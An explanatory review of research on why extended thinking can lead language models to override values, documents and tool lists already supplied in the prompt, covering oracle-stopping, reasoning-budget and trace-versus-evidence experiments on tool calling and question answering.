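# When extended thinking makes language models abandon information given in the prompt

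## What extended thinking is and how it can lose supplied information

In extended thinking, a large language model writes out reasoning before it answers. This usually helps, most of all on mathematics, programming and long tasks with many steps, and the strongest models of late 2026 do it by default. On some tasks, however, scores fall when thinking is on. In some of these failures, the prompt already contained what the model needed, such as an order number, a document or a rule, but the model acted on something else. Researchers disagree about why. Their explanations include later reasoning that overrides a correct decision, reliance on the reasoning text instead of the prompt, a habit of searching, the training behind reasoning models, and the tests themselves.

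### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In non-thinking mode, the model draws an answer y from p(y | x), the probability of each possible answer given the prompt x.

In thinking mode, the model generates a reasoning trace z before it answers. It samples the trace token by token from p(z | x), where x is the prompt, and then samples the answer y in the same way from p(y | x, z). The full prompt is still in the input when the model writes the answer, but so is the trace, which may run to thousands of tokens and may already contain a conclusion. If the user wrote one order number and the trace contains another, both influence the next token, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the user's number prevails.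 A model "loses" supplied information, meaning the values, documents, instructions and tool lists already in the prompt, when it fails to use that information even though it is still in the input.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to extended thinking in the company's Claude models, explains that a model that answers in one pass has no room for scratch work. While thinking, Claude restates the request, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail, and the final answer draws on all of this. The restatement is a second copy of the request and can differ from the original.

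Outsiders often cannot check whether a model's reasoning lost information from the prompt. Anthropic gives developers at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. OpenAI does not show its reasoning tokens, though it bills for them and they take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at once. The sample code in *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese company DeepSeek's guide to its own models, collects the reasoning text in a separate field. Outsiders need a model that makes this text available if they want to find the sentence where a value went missing.

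### Tool calls and retrieval

Many of the reported losses involve tools. A developer lists functions in the prompt, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the function's name and arguments. The developer's program runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model thinks and calls `get_weather`, the program returns "20°C, sunny", and the model puts that into a sentence. Longer tasks repeat the cycle many times, often with more thinking between calls. People call a model that works this way an agent.

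Retrieval adds documents in a similar way. Either a program searches a collection in advance and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt, or the model calls a search tool. In the first case, the passages are supplied information from the start, so a further search may be redundant.

### Switching thinking on

The simplest way to control extended thinking is a switch in the programming interface. DeepSeek offers one, along with a setting for reasoning effort, which influences how much the model thinks. OpenAI has up to seven effort levels, from "none" to "max", and each model supports only some of them. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the levels affect how often Claude thinks as well as how deeply. It always thinks at "max", almost always thinks at "high", and skips thinking on simple tasks at "low". A test with thinking turned on may therefore include answers that the model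 gave without thinking first.

Users can also ask the model to think more. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message, but warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording. This method also works to some extent on models without a thinking mode, which then reason in the visible answer. Its drawback in an experiment is that it changes the prompt along with the amount of thinking.

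These settings are not comparable across companies. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, both with light thinking on and with thinking off or at its minimum. With light thinking on, the average trace was 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84 for GPT-5.5, 532 for Gemini 3 Flash, 912 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The longest average was about 80 times the shortest, though the condition was nominally the same. For Gemini, the "off" condition was a "minimal" level at which the model still thinks a little. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as relative guidelines and does not guarantee token counts.

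Setting every model to its maximum thinking level does not solve the problem. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, tried this with six models in a guessing game but had to make an exception for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At "high", that model used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on a single call and reached its output limit before it finished answering. A response cut off this way scores zero, even though the model has not abandoned any information in the prompt.

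Some mismatches happen silently:

- A request to a Gemini 3 model that uses only the older token budget gets the model's default level and no error message, as Potash discovered.
- Vercel, whose gateway passes requests on to many companies' models, translates every effort level except "low" into "high" for Gemini 3 models unless the developer uses Google's own setting.
- Default levels change between generations. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 does not reason unless the developer asks for it, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning models default to medium effort and cannot switch reasoning off.
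- Some Claude models let a developer force a tool call while thinking is on. The response then starts with the call and contains no thinking, according to Anthropic.

The last of these could undo a tool-use experiment completely, because the "thinking" condition would contain no thinking at the moment of the call.

For these reasons, the most informative test compares the same model with thinking on and off, keeping everything else fixed. This test is becoming harder to run on the best models. Anthropic does not allow thinking to be turned off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, OpenAI rejects the "none" setting for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists "low" as the lowest level for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On these models, testers can only compare more thinking with less. Where thinking can be turned off, doing so can cause other faults. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 sometimes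 writes a tool call as plain text when thinking is disabled, which would make thinking look better than it is.

### One order number and four failures

In this constructed example, a shop runs an assistant whose prompt contains the shop's cancellation rules and a list of three tools: `find_orders`, which takes a customer's name, and `cancel_order` and `open_return`, which each take an order number. A user signs in as Maria Lopez and writes, "Please cancel order 48213." In non-thinking mode, the assistant calls `cancel_order` with 48213. In thinking mode, the trace begins with the idea that it would be prudent to confirm the order first. The model calls `find_orders` with her name and gets back two orders, 48377 from yesterday and 48213 from last week. The trace continues with a guess that customers usually want to cancel their latest purchase, and the model cancels 48377.

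Two things went wrong. First, the model **searched for what the user had given it**. This is a form of over-searching, which means calling a search tool when the search does not help or is not needed. If the model had then cancelled 48213, the search would only have added a little time and expense, and it could even be defended as a check, since people do mistype order numbers. The serious failure is that the model **replaced a supplied value**. It could have done this without searching, for instance by transposing two digits while restating the request, or by changing 48213 to "ORD-48213" because order numbers often look like that.

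Suppose instead that the prompt shows order 48213 as already shipped, and the rules require `open_return` for shipped orders. If the model calls `cancel_order` anyway because most shops would allow it, it has **ignored a supplied document**. If it calls `cancel_by_email`, a function that appears nowhere in the prompt, it has **ignored the list of available tools**. Calling a nonexistent tool is one kind of tool hallucination, a term that also covers calls to a real tool that does not fit the task.

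In the strict sense, a model abandons supplied information when it acts on something it inferred, remembered or searched for instead of correct information in the prompt. Searching for information the prompt already contains does not count on its own, and neither does departing from a supplied number that is wrong.

A test that checks only whether the model took the right action on the right order gives zero to a model that uses the wrong number, ignores the rule or invents a function, but full marks to one that searches needlessly. To tell these mistakes apart, a researcher has to compare the name and arguments of each call with the prompt. Few studies do so, and most report accuracy. Models in non-thinking mode can make all four mistakes too, so bad traces alone cannot show that thinking caused them.

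### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

Unhelpful thinking is usually called overthinking, a term that has had two meanings from early on. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, applied it to image classifiers, which process a picture in a series of layers. They attached small classifiers at six points inside each network to see what it would have answered if it had stopped there. For up to about 95% of pictures, a right answer was available before the last layer, so the remaining computation was wasteful. In up to about half of a network's errors, an internal classifier had been right but the final answer was wrong, an effect they called destructive.

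When researchers first applied the term "overthinking" to reasoning models, they mostly meant waste. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked models for the sum of 2 and 3 and found that those built to reason at length used 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones. One response contained thirteen solutions. On three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a right answer. Their main efficiency score counts a response as successful if any solution in it is right, so it cannot show whether the model kept the right answer or found it and then dropped it.

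In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking from harmful overthinking. They cut a reasoning trace at every line break, add a fixed phrase that forces the model to answer at once, and record whether the answer is right. Let cᵢ be 1 if the answer after step i is right and 0 if it is wrong, with c₀ for no reasoning and c_N for the complete trace. If some earlier cᵢ is 1, the extra steps were merely verbose when c_N is also 1 and harmful when c_N is 0.

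This definition depends on whether answers are right or wrong, whatever the cause, so an arithmetic slip counts as much as a forgotten order number. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites cases closer to abandonment, in which models received the correct answer in advance, discarded it and went back to thinking.

### Net change and tasks spoiled

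Average accuracy can conceal a good deal of harmful overthinking. Take a constructed test of 100 tasks, which one model attempts in both modes:

| | Right without thinking | Wrong without thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with thinking** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Wrong with thinking** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Thinking spoiled 15 tasks and rescued 10, so accuracy fell from 75% to 70%. The two averages alone don't show how many tasks were spoiled. With totals of 75 and 70, the number could be as low as 5, if thinking rescued nothing, or as high as 30, if it rescued all 25 tasks that the model had failed without it. Thinking can also spoil tasks when accuracy rises. If the 10 and the 15 in the table were swapped, accuracy would rise by 5 points even though thinking spoiled 10 tasks.

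Caldarella and colleagues found this pattern when they tested ThinkLite-VL, a model that reasons about images, on a set of multiple-choice questions called VMCBench. The model scored 75.7% when made to answer immediately and 75.1% when it reasoned, so reasoning appeared to have little effect. But on 9.2% of the questions, it reached the right answer at some point and finished with a wrong one. That figure doesn't exactly match the "spoiled" cell of the table because it includes questions where the right answer first appeared partway through the trace.

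Some of the changes in outcome when thinking is turned on are noise. Models usually pick tokens somewhat randomly, and Potash saw the same game go from a win to a loss under identical settings. In Madur's experiment, agreement among the five models barely changed with thinking (0.78 against 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while individual models reversed their verdicts on 1% to 9% of the scenarios. But three repetitions within a single setting also disagreed on up to 7% of scenarios. Madur reduced this noise by comparing majority votes across the three repetitions. If a study compares only one run in each mode, some of the tasks that thinking appears to spoil would probably have flipped on a second attempt with thinking still off.

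## The view that the model reaches the right tool call and then overwrites it

When thinking causes a model to fail a task, the model may have worked out the right tool call early in its trace and later replaced it with a wrong one. Researchers can test this explanation on any model whose reasoning they can edit. If it is correct, stopping the model earlier should produce the right call.

### The ThinkBrake oracle experiment

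Oh, Song and colleagues ran this check in the workshop paper *ThinkBrake* (2025). They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model that always thinks before it answers, and tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a set of tests of whether models produce correct tool calls. The procedure, known as oracle stopping, goes as follows:

1. The model reads a request and a list of functions, then writes a full reasoning trace and a tool call.
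2. The researchers cut the trace at the end of every sentence.
3. At each cut they insert the token that normally ends the thinking, so the model has to write a tool call from the reasoning it has produced so far.
4. They compare all these calls with the correct one and choose, with hindsight, the best stopping point for each task.

With full traces, 85.8% of the calls were right. With oracle stopping the figure was 94.2%, and the model used 80% to 94% fewer tokens. In a longer version of the paper, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) give results for four kinds of BFCL task:

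| Task type | Functions listed | Calls needed | Full trace | Oracle stopping | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one | 88.2% | 91.5% | 81.3% |
| Multiple | several | one | 90.5% | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| Parallel | one | several | 93.5% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| Multi-parallel | several | several | 90.5% | 95.5% | 90.1% |
| **Average** | | | 90.7% | 95.4% | 88.7% |

The gain here is 4.7 points, compared with 8.4 in the workshop paper, mostly because the model scored higher with full traces. Even so, oracle stopping corrected about half of the failures. Full traces averaged roughly 1,000 to 1,600 tokens, so the chosen stopping points came about 60 to 200 tokens in. On four sets of mathematics problems, the same procedure raised average accuracy from 84.9% to 94.4% but cut token use by only 54%. The tool tasks left less room for improvement, and the right answer was available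 much sooner than in mathematics.

Oh and colleagues conclude that small reasoning models form a valid call, with the right function and arguments, and then corrupt the arguments. They annotated the incorrect outputs and attributed a substantial fraction of the failures to overthinking. If a model corrupts an order number that the user typed, it has abandoned information in the strict sense. But many arguments in BFCL need some interpretation, and a model can get those wrong without abandoning anything in the prompt.

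A trace from Song and colleagues shows the difference. The user asks for the area and "perimeter" of a circle of radius 5, and then for the circumference of another circle whose diameter is 10. The model works out that "perimeter" must mean circumference, converts the radius to a diameter of 10 because the function requires one, and writes out three calls that it labels correct. Then it returns to the fact that two of the three calls are identical. It still has both numbers right, but it starts to reconsider what the user meant.

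Similar reversals occur in mathematics. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines cases where a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek's R1 solved a competition problem with a small token budget and failed it with a larger one. In 54 of 80 randomly chosen cases (67.5%), the model had explicitly abandoned a correct answer. On one counting problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had gone back to check its work, flagged a possible overcount, and changed the answer to 198. Another 16 failures came from exploring a different line of reasoning and 10 from degraded output. Because the sample includes only failures of this kind, these proportions don't measure how often a larger budget makes the model fail a problem it had solved.

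### Lucky hits

The written traces leave little doubt that overwriting happens. The oracle scores are weaker evidence of how often it happens, because selecting the best of many attempts will include some that were correct by luck.

Suppose a model has no settled answer, and each time someone stops it, it produces the right call with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

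1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the workshop experiment, 14.2% of the tasks failed with full traces, and oracle stopping rescued 59% of those. Four independent stops, each with a 20% chance of producing the correct call, would rescue the same share, since 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. A trace of a thousand tokens can easily contain forty sentences, and with forty stops, a 5% chance at each would rescue 87%.

In practice, the cuts are not independent, because neighbouring ones share nearly all their text and will usually give the same call. Forty cuts may therefore amount to only a few separate chances. But the procedure is still biased, because it counts any cut where the model happens to be right as a recovered answer and ignores the cuts where it is wrong. A fairer comparison would also run the full trace several times and keep the best result.

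The problem is more serious for multiple-choice questions. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3 at the first point where it gave a correct answer, which raised its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 55.8% to 77.9%. Each question has four options, and the researchers could check the answer at about 125 steps in the average trace.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that the right answers models reach and then lose are not just lucky guesses. A lucky guess should be easier when the model picks from a few options than when it writes its own answer, so luck should produce more lost answers on multiple-choice questions. In their tests of models that reason about images, the models instead lost a right answer on 11% of the multiple-choice questions they had solved at some point and on 24% of the free-form ones. This is evidence against pure guessing, but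 the two groups contain different questions, and a model that finishes with a wrong answer more often has more chances to have an earlier right answer counted as lost.

It is better to pick the stopping points without knowing how the trace ends. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this for mathematics. For each point t in a trace, they define two probabilities:

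- πₜ is the probability that the model's answer would be right if it stopped now.
- Φₜ is the probability that its final answer will be right if it carries on.

The average benefit of stopping at t is πₜ − Φₜ. To estimate it, researchers checked a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer every 512 tokens and took the first point in each trace where the answer was correct, whether or not the trace later went wrong. From each of these 379 points, they let the model continue four times, sampling new tokens each time.

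Continuing from these points lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points, the model kept the right answer in all four continuations. The losses came mainly from a few problems. Twelve of the original traces had ended wrong, and from those points only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the answer, compared with 98.0% from the other points. So some losses are repeatable and not just sampling noise, but the model reliably kept most right answers in this experiment.

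Oracle stopping also gained much less here, 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. This may be partly because Zhou and colleagues stopped the models less often. On a matched set of 240 traces, they counted 5 lost answers when checking every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and 7 when checking every 256. Checking after every sentence would probably find more, though some of those would be lucky guesses.

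In another experiment, they inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of these points, telling the model it had made an error and giving a wrong number as the answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let the model continue thinking, 93.6% of its final answers were right, almost the same as without the false correction. The answer a model gives when interrupted may therefore be a poor guide to the answer it has reached.

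These results may not apply to tool use. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a typical BFCL trace would end after two or three of their checks. A wrong call can also have consequences before the model can correct itself.

It is also unclear whether the model always has a decision to overwrite. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports predictions of tool mistakes based on a model's internal activity. For unnecessary tool calls by Qwen3-4B, the predictions had an average precision of 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of thinking, where 1 is perfect. The decision to make an unnecessary call therefore seems to form during thinking. This is consistent with thinking causing the mistake, but it does not show that the model had first decided against the call. The opposite mistake, leaving out a call that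 the task needs, was already fairly predictable at the end of the prompt.

### Removing all thinking

Even if the right call is usually available so early, Qwen3-4B-Thinking did worse without thinking. When Song and colleagues ended its reasoning as soon as it began, its average over six groups of tool tasks fell from 84.3% to 66.6%.

Nearly four fifths of that drop comes from two small groups of tasks in the newer part of BFCL, where accuracy fell from 87.5% to 37.5% on parallel tasks and from 79.2% to 45.8% on multi-parallel ones. The scores are consistent with groups of only 16 and 24 tasks, yet each group counts for a sixth of the average. In the older part of BFCL, where these groups are larger, accuracy fell less but still clearly, from 93.5% to 79.5% on parallel tasks and from 90.5% to 83.0% on multi-parallel ones. Removing the thinking made little difference on Meta-Tool, which tests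 whether a model picks a suitable tool.

Thinking therefore seems to matter most when one request needs several calls and the model has to work out how many to make and what goes into each. The effect also depends on the model. Qwen3-32B, which can work with or without thinking, fell only from 80.9% to 79.7% without it across a wider set of ten groups. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had little training in answering without a trace, which may explain part of its larger loss.

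So the explanation must be that the model needs some thinking but too much does harm. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures that fit this only loosely. In one kind, the model finds the answer with a single plain search query when thinking is off. When thinking is on, it settles on a guess about part of the problem and searches for confirmation. But the good query comes from a separate run, so the thinking model may never have formed it. To find out whether more thinking does the damage, a researcher needs to vary the amount.

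### Six reasoning budgets

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) fixed the amount of reasoning in advance, so the main results do not depend on hindsight. The test used 200 BFCL tasks of the "multiple" type, each listing two to four functions, only one of them correct. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is small and has no thinking mode, so Qi prompted it to reason.

For a budget of d tokens, the prompt tells the model to think step by step in at most d tokens. The program stops the reasoning at d tokens, even in the middle of a sentence, then adds a line announcing the function call, and the model writes the call. With a budget of 0, the model writes the call immediately. It always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling plays no part. This is what happened to the 200 tasks at each budget:

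| Budget (tokens) | Correct | Invented function | Wrong listed function | Right function, wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 1.5% |

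A short reasoning budget greatly improved accuracy, almost entirely because the model stopped choosing the wrong function from the list. In a typical 32-token trace, the model notes that Heron's formula gives the area of a triangle from its sides, then calls the function with that name. On a subset of 100 tasks, accuracy was highest with even shorter budgets, at 68.0% with 8 tokens and 69.0% with 16. Still, across all 200 tasks, going from 0 to 32 tokens corrected 60 wrong answers but made 20 correct ones wrong.

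Accuracy declined beyond 32 tokens, and by 256 it was well below the score without reasoning. Every budget covers the same 200 tasks, so the decline cannot come from easy tasks dropping out of the average. Zhou and colleagues found that this effect often explains falling accuracy curves in mathematics, which usually average over the traces still running at each length. Easy problems finish early, so the average drops even when no answer gets worse.

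The errors look different from those that Oh and colleagues describe. Between 32 and 256 tokens, accuracy fell by 39 points. Calls to the wrong listed function rose by 26.5 points, calls to invented functions by 15.5 and unreadable calls by 1.5. Wrong arguments fell by 4.5 points, so corrupted arguments did not drive the drop in accuracy.

The arguments did get worse, though the totals don't show it. A call is counted under "wrong arguments" only if its function is right, which was true of 96% of calls at 32 tokens but only 52.5% at 256. Among calls with the right function, the share with wrong arguments rose from 33% to 52%. If it had stayed at 33%, accuracy at 256 tokens would have been about 35% instead of 25%. So wrong functions explain most of the fall in accuracy, and wrong arguments explain a smaller part.

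Counting invented functions is the closest this experiment comes to directly measuring how often the model abandoned information in the prompt. The prompt listed the available functions, but at 512 tokens the model named a function that was not on the list in a fifth of the tasks. A wrong choice from the list is harder to classify, since the model may have used the list and misjudged which function was suitable.

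Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, had an even steeper rise and fall, from 40.5% with no reasoning to 82.5% at 32 tokens, then down to 36.0% at 128 and 18.0% at 256. Qi saved only the first 300 characters of each output, so there is no breakdown of its errors at the longer budgets.

### Whether the models were only filling space

The obvious objection is that a small model with no training in long reasoning had nothing useful to add but kept generating text until it reached 256 tokens. Neither Qwen2.5 model ever ended its reasoning early, at any budget.

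Some of the errors look like the result of padding. In one task about weather data, the model picked a suitable function with 32 reasoning tokens, but with 256 it called `photosynthesis.process`, which is unrelated to weather. In some 7-billion-parameter outputs that Qi prints from a related test, the model starts writing its function call within the 32 tokens meant for reasoning. Later, where the arguments should be, it writes the opening of a new user message. Perhaps the models finish the real task, start inventing another, and then make a call that belongs to the invented one. This is a guess about the long traces, but it would explain calls to functions that doubt about the weather task would not lead the model to choose.

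Qi replies that the models filled every budget completely, so they had no natural stopping point for the budget to push them past, and attributes the decline to worse reasoning rather than the forced length. The evidence for this is thin because Qi counted the token that ends the whole response. A model that has finished reasoning but still has to write a function call would not be expected to produce that token, so its absence is equally consistent with padding.

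Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, scored 29.5% without reasoning, 86.0% with a budget of 32 tokens, 66.5% with 256 and 57.5% with 512. With a budget of 256, it ended its reasoning early in 68% of the tasks and used 184 tokens on average. It never fell below its score without reasoning, which Qi attributes to its ability to stop. If so, much of the Qwen2.5 collapse probably comes from not stopping. Padding may not be the only cause, because Phi-3-mini still lost 19.5 points between 32 and 256 tokens. Comparing the accuracy of traces that ended early with that of traces that filled the budget would help separate padding from other causes, but Qi reports only the combined accuracy.

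Qi also tested whether the models had forgotten the required format. Repeating the format instructions just before the call raised accuracy at 32 tokens from 63.0% to 75.0% on 100 tasks, but lowered it at 256 tokens from 22.0% to 15.0%. Forgetting the format is therefore an unlikely cause of the collapse.

The most telling result comes from a version of the test in which the models reasoned freely but had to choose a function from the list. The program selected the listed name to which the model gave the highest probability. After 256 tokens of reasoning, Qi recorded no wrong choice of function for either Qwen2.5 model, and the smaller one's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 58.0%. The smaller model could still recognise the right function after a long trace, but it made errors when it could write any name. This fits drift in the generated text better than a deliberate switch to another function.

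At 256 tokens, the restriction raised the larger model's score only from 18.0% to 33.5%, even though the model now always called the right function. With the same restriction at 32 tokens, it scored 63.5%, so the 30-point drop with longer reasoning came entirely from wrong function arguments. This is much closer to the failure that Oh and colleagues describe.

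## The view that the reasoning trace displaces the prompt as the source of the answer

A thinking model can also lose information without ever reaching the right answer in its trace. Suppose the shop assistant miscopies order 48213 as 48231 in the first line of its reasoning and continues with the wrong number. Oracle stopping after that line would not recover the right number, and the tool call may repeat the wrong one. On this view, thinking leads to errors because the model answers from the trace and largely stops using the prompt.

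### Setting a trace against the evidence

Accuracy with thinking on and off can't show which text an answer came from, because the trace and the prompt usually agree. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, made them disagree on purpose. They used two collections of questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, in which the answer depends on facts from several paragraphs of text. The procedure has five steps:

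1. Take the paragraphs that support the answer. This is the original evidence, E₀, and its answer is a₀.
2. Replace a₀ throughout those paragraphs with a different answer of the same type, a₁, such as another city. This is the edited evidence, E₁.
3. Check with another model that E₀ leads to a₀ and E₁ leads to a₁. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.
4. Have the tested model write a trace from each version, r₀ from E₀ and r₁ from E₁. Keep the pair only if each trace states its own answer and not the other one.
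5. Ask for a final answer under all four combinations of evidence and trace.

| | Trace r₀ | Trace r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence E₀** | both support a₀ | evidence supports a₀, trace supports a₁ |
| **Evidence E₁** | evidence supports a₁, trace supports a₀ | both support a₁ |

In one HotpotQA pair, the edited version changes the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. The model reasons from the edited text, and the researchers restore the original text before it answers. If the model still gives the edited birthplace, it has followed its reasoning trace, since that birthplace no longer appears anywhere else, whereas the original birthplace would show that it followed the restored text.

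The models gave their answers in two ways. In continuation, the prompt holds the question and the evidence, the stored trace fills the model's own thinking block, and the model writes a short answer directly after it. This is the layout of ordinary thinking mode. In a separate call, the researchers send a new request with thinking off, which contains the question, then the trace as plain text, then the evidence. These are the results for the conflicting combinations, with three open models:

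| Questions | Model | Continuation: followed evidence | Continuation: followed trace | Separate call: followed evidence | Separate call: followed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA | Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 77.6% | 74.2% | 19.8% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 72.2% | 60.1% | 34.0% |
| MuSiQue | gpt-oss-20b | 11.8% | 82.6% | 62.1% | 31.1% |
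| MuSiQue | Gemma4-E4B | 9.5% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 27.7% |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B | 10.7% | 79.8% | 40.7% | 52.3% |

The models could read the evidence. With a placeholder in place of the trace, and still in the continuation setup, gpt-oss-20b answered 92.0% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly. With a conflicting trace in that position, it gave the answer in the evidence only 24.0% of the time. On MuSiQue, the figure fell from 82.8% to 11.8%.

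Half of these conflicts pair a trace from the edited text with the original evidence. A model that follows the trace in these cases has abandoned correct information it was given, and it can't be relying on memory, because the edited answer is false. The three models did this in 62% to 82% of cases under continuation. In the other half, the evidence is false and the trace states the true answer. The models followed the trace even more often there, perhaps because they already knew the answer or because the edited paragraphs still hinted at it.

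Larger models followed the evidence somewhat more often under continuation. On the HotpotQA pairs shared by all four tested sizes of Qwen3, the rate rose from 8.7% with 4 billion parameters to 21.4% with 32 billion. This gain of about 13 points is much smaller than the 46 points Qwen3-14B gained from a separate call.

### Why the trace wins

Continuation and the separate call differ in where the trace is placed, which text comes last and what the instruction says. Li, Shi and Li therefore ran a version of the separate call that changed only the order, putting the evidence before the trace. On HotpotQA, evidence-following fell from 74.2% to 37.8% for Gemma4-E4B and from 60.1% to 28.8% for Qwen3-14B. Across both sets of questions, order alone accounted for 60% to 91% of the gap between continuation and the separate call for these two models. Order mattered much less for gpt-oss-20b, which fell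 from 78.0% to 70.8% on HotpotQA. Most of its gap must therefore come from the thinking block or the instruction, which the experiment did not separate.

Labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning raised evidence-following by 3 to 8 points, although one might expect a model to trust its own reasoning more than someone else's.

The end of the trace carries much of its influence. In a related test, the models reasoned and answered with all the paragraphs in the prompt, relevant and irrelevant, and the researchers changed only the trace before the answer. These are the shares of answers that matched the reference exactly on MuSiQue:

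| Trace given to the model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Only the last line | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Everything except the last line | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| A placeholder | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| A trace for a different question | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The last line of the trace helped the smaller model as much as the whole trace did. The larger model kept more than half of the benefit without that line, probably because earlier lines often contain the answer too. The most striking result is in the bottom row, where an irrelevant trace led to far worse results than no trace, even though the question and all the paragraphs were still in the prompt.

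A smaller edit has a similar effect. The researchers took questions that the four Qwen3 models had answered correctly and replaced the right answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Although all the evidence was still in the prompt, 39.9% to 63.6% of the right answers became wrong, depending on the model and the set of questions. In 27.5% to 41.8% of the edited cases, the model answered with the inserted title. Deleting the step of the trace closest to the supporting evidence made only 5% to 16% of the answers wrong, and rewording the trace while keeping its names and numbers made even fewer wrong.

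A researcher who only deletes traces to see whether they matter would miss this difference. When the trace and the evidence agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by similar amounts in continuation and in a separate call, differing by at most 4.7 points. Models made similar use of a good trace in both settings, but they were far more likely to follow a bad one in continuation.

### Checking the trace and writing a new one

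Telling Qwen3-14B to check its reasoning did not make it follow the evidence more often in a test by Li, Shi and Li on 638 HotpotQA pairs. The added instruction said that the reasoning might be outdated, that the model should check each step against the evidence, and that it should follow the evidence if the two disagreed. Evidence-following was 12.9% with the instruction and 14.1% without it.

When the model could instead reason again from the current evidence, with the old trace included as notes that might be wrong, its rate of following the evidence rose to 86.6%, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning on the same texts.

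The output lengths suggest why. With the checking instruction, the old trace still filled the thinking block and the model wrote only about nine new tokens, as it had without the instruction, so it had to do any checking while producing a short answer. Reasoning again added a new trace and roughly doubled the total text, from 77 to 145 tokens. The most recent conclusion before the answer then came from the right evidence. The old trace also now came before the evidence, which helps by itself. The result is therefore evidence against this kind of instruction, but it leaves open whether a model could check its trace successfully if it had room to write.

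The models in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics test recovered from false corrections when they could write more before answering, so a wrong statement in a trace seems to do most harm when the model has to answer immediately.

Rewriting also worked on unedited traces. In another experiment, the models reasoned from irrelevant paragraphs alone, mostly failed, and were then given the right paragraphs. gpt-oss-20b had failed 1,578 HotpotQA questions under both continuation and a separate call. With the old trace left in place, the right paragraphs fixed 4.1% of these failures under continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. A new trace written from the right paragraphs fixed about 50% either way, so the way of answering mattered only while the bad trace was present.

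### From built conflicts to ordinary use

These experiments measure what happens once a trace contains a wrong conclusion. In ordinary use, the model reasons and answers from the same prompt, so its trace contradicts the prompt only if it makes a mistake while reasoning. If q is the share of traces that end by contradicting the prompt, and d is the share of those in which the answer follows the trace, then q × d is the share of tasks that fail this way. Li, Shi and Li show that d can be around 0.7. At that rate, if one trace in a hundred miscopied an order number, 0.7% of tasks would fail, and if one in ten did, 7% would. Their experiments don't measure q, because they created every conflict themselves and kept only pairs whose traces stated the competing answers outright.

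On the unedited questions, traces seem to have helped more than they hurt. With both relevant and irrelevant paragraphs present, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's score under continuation by 7.7 points on HotpotQA and 17.0 on MuSiQue. Across all the models, a fresh trace written from only the relevant paragraphs corrected 10% to 27% of the ordinary failures. This is a high estimate of the share caused by bad traces, because removing the irrelevant paragraphs also makes the task easier.

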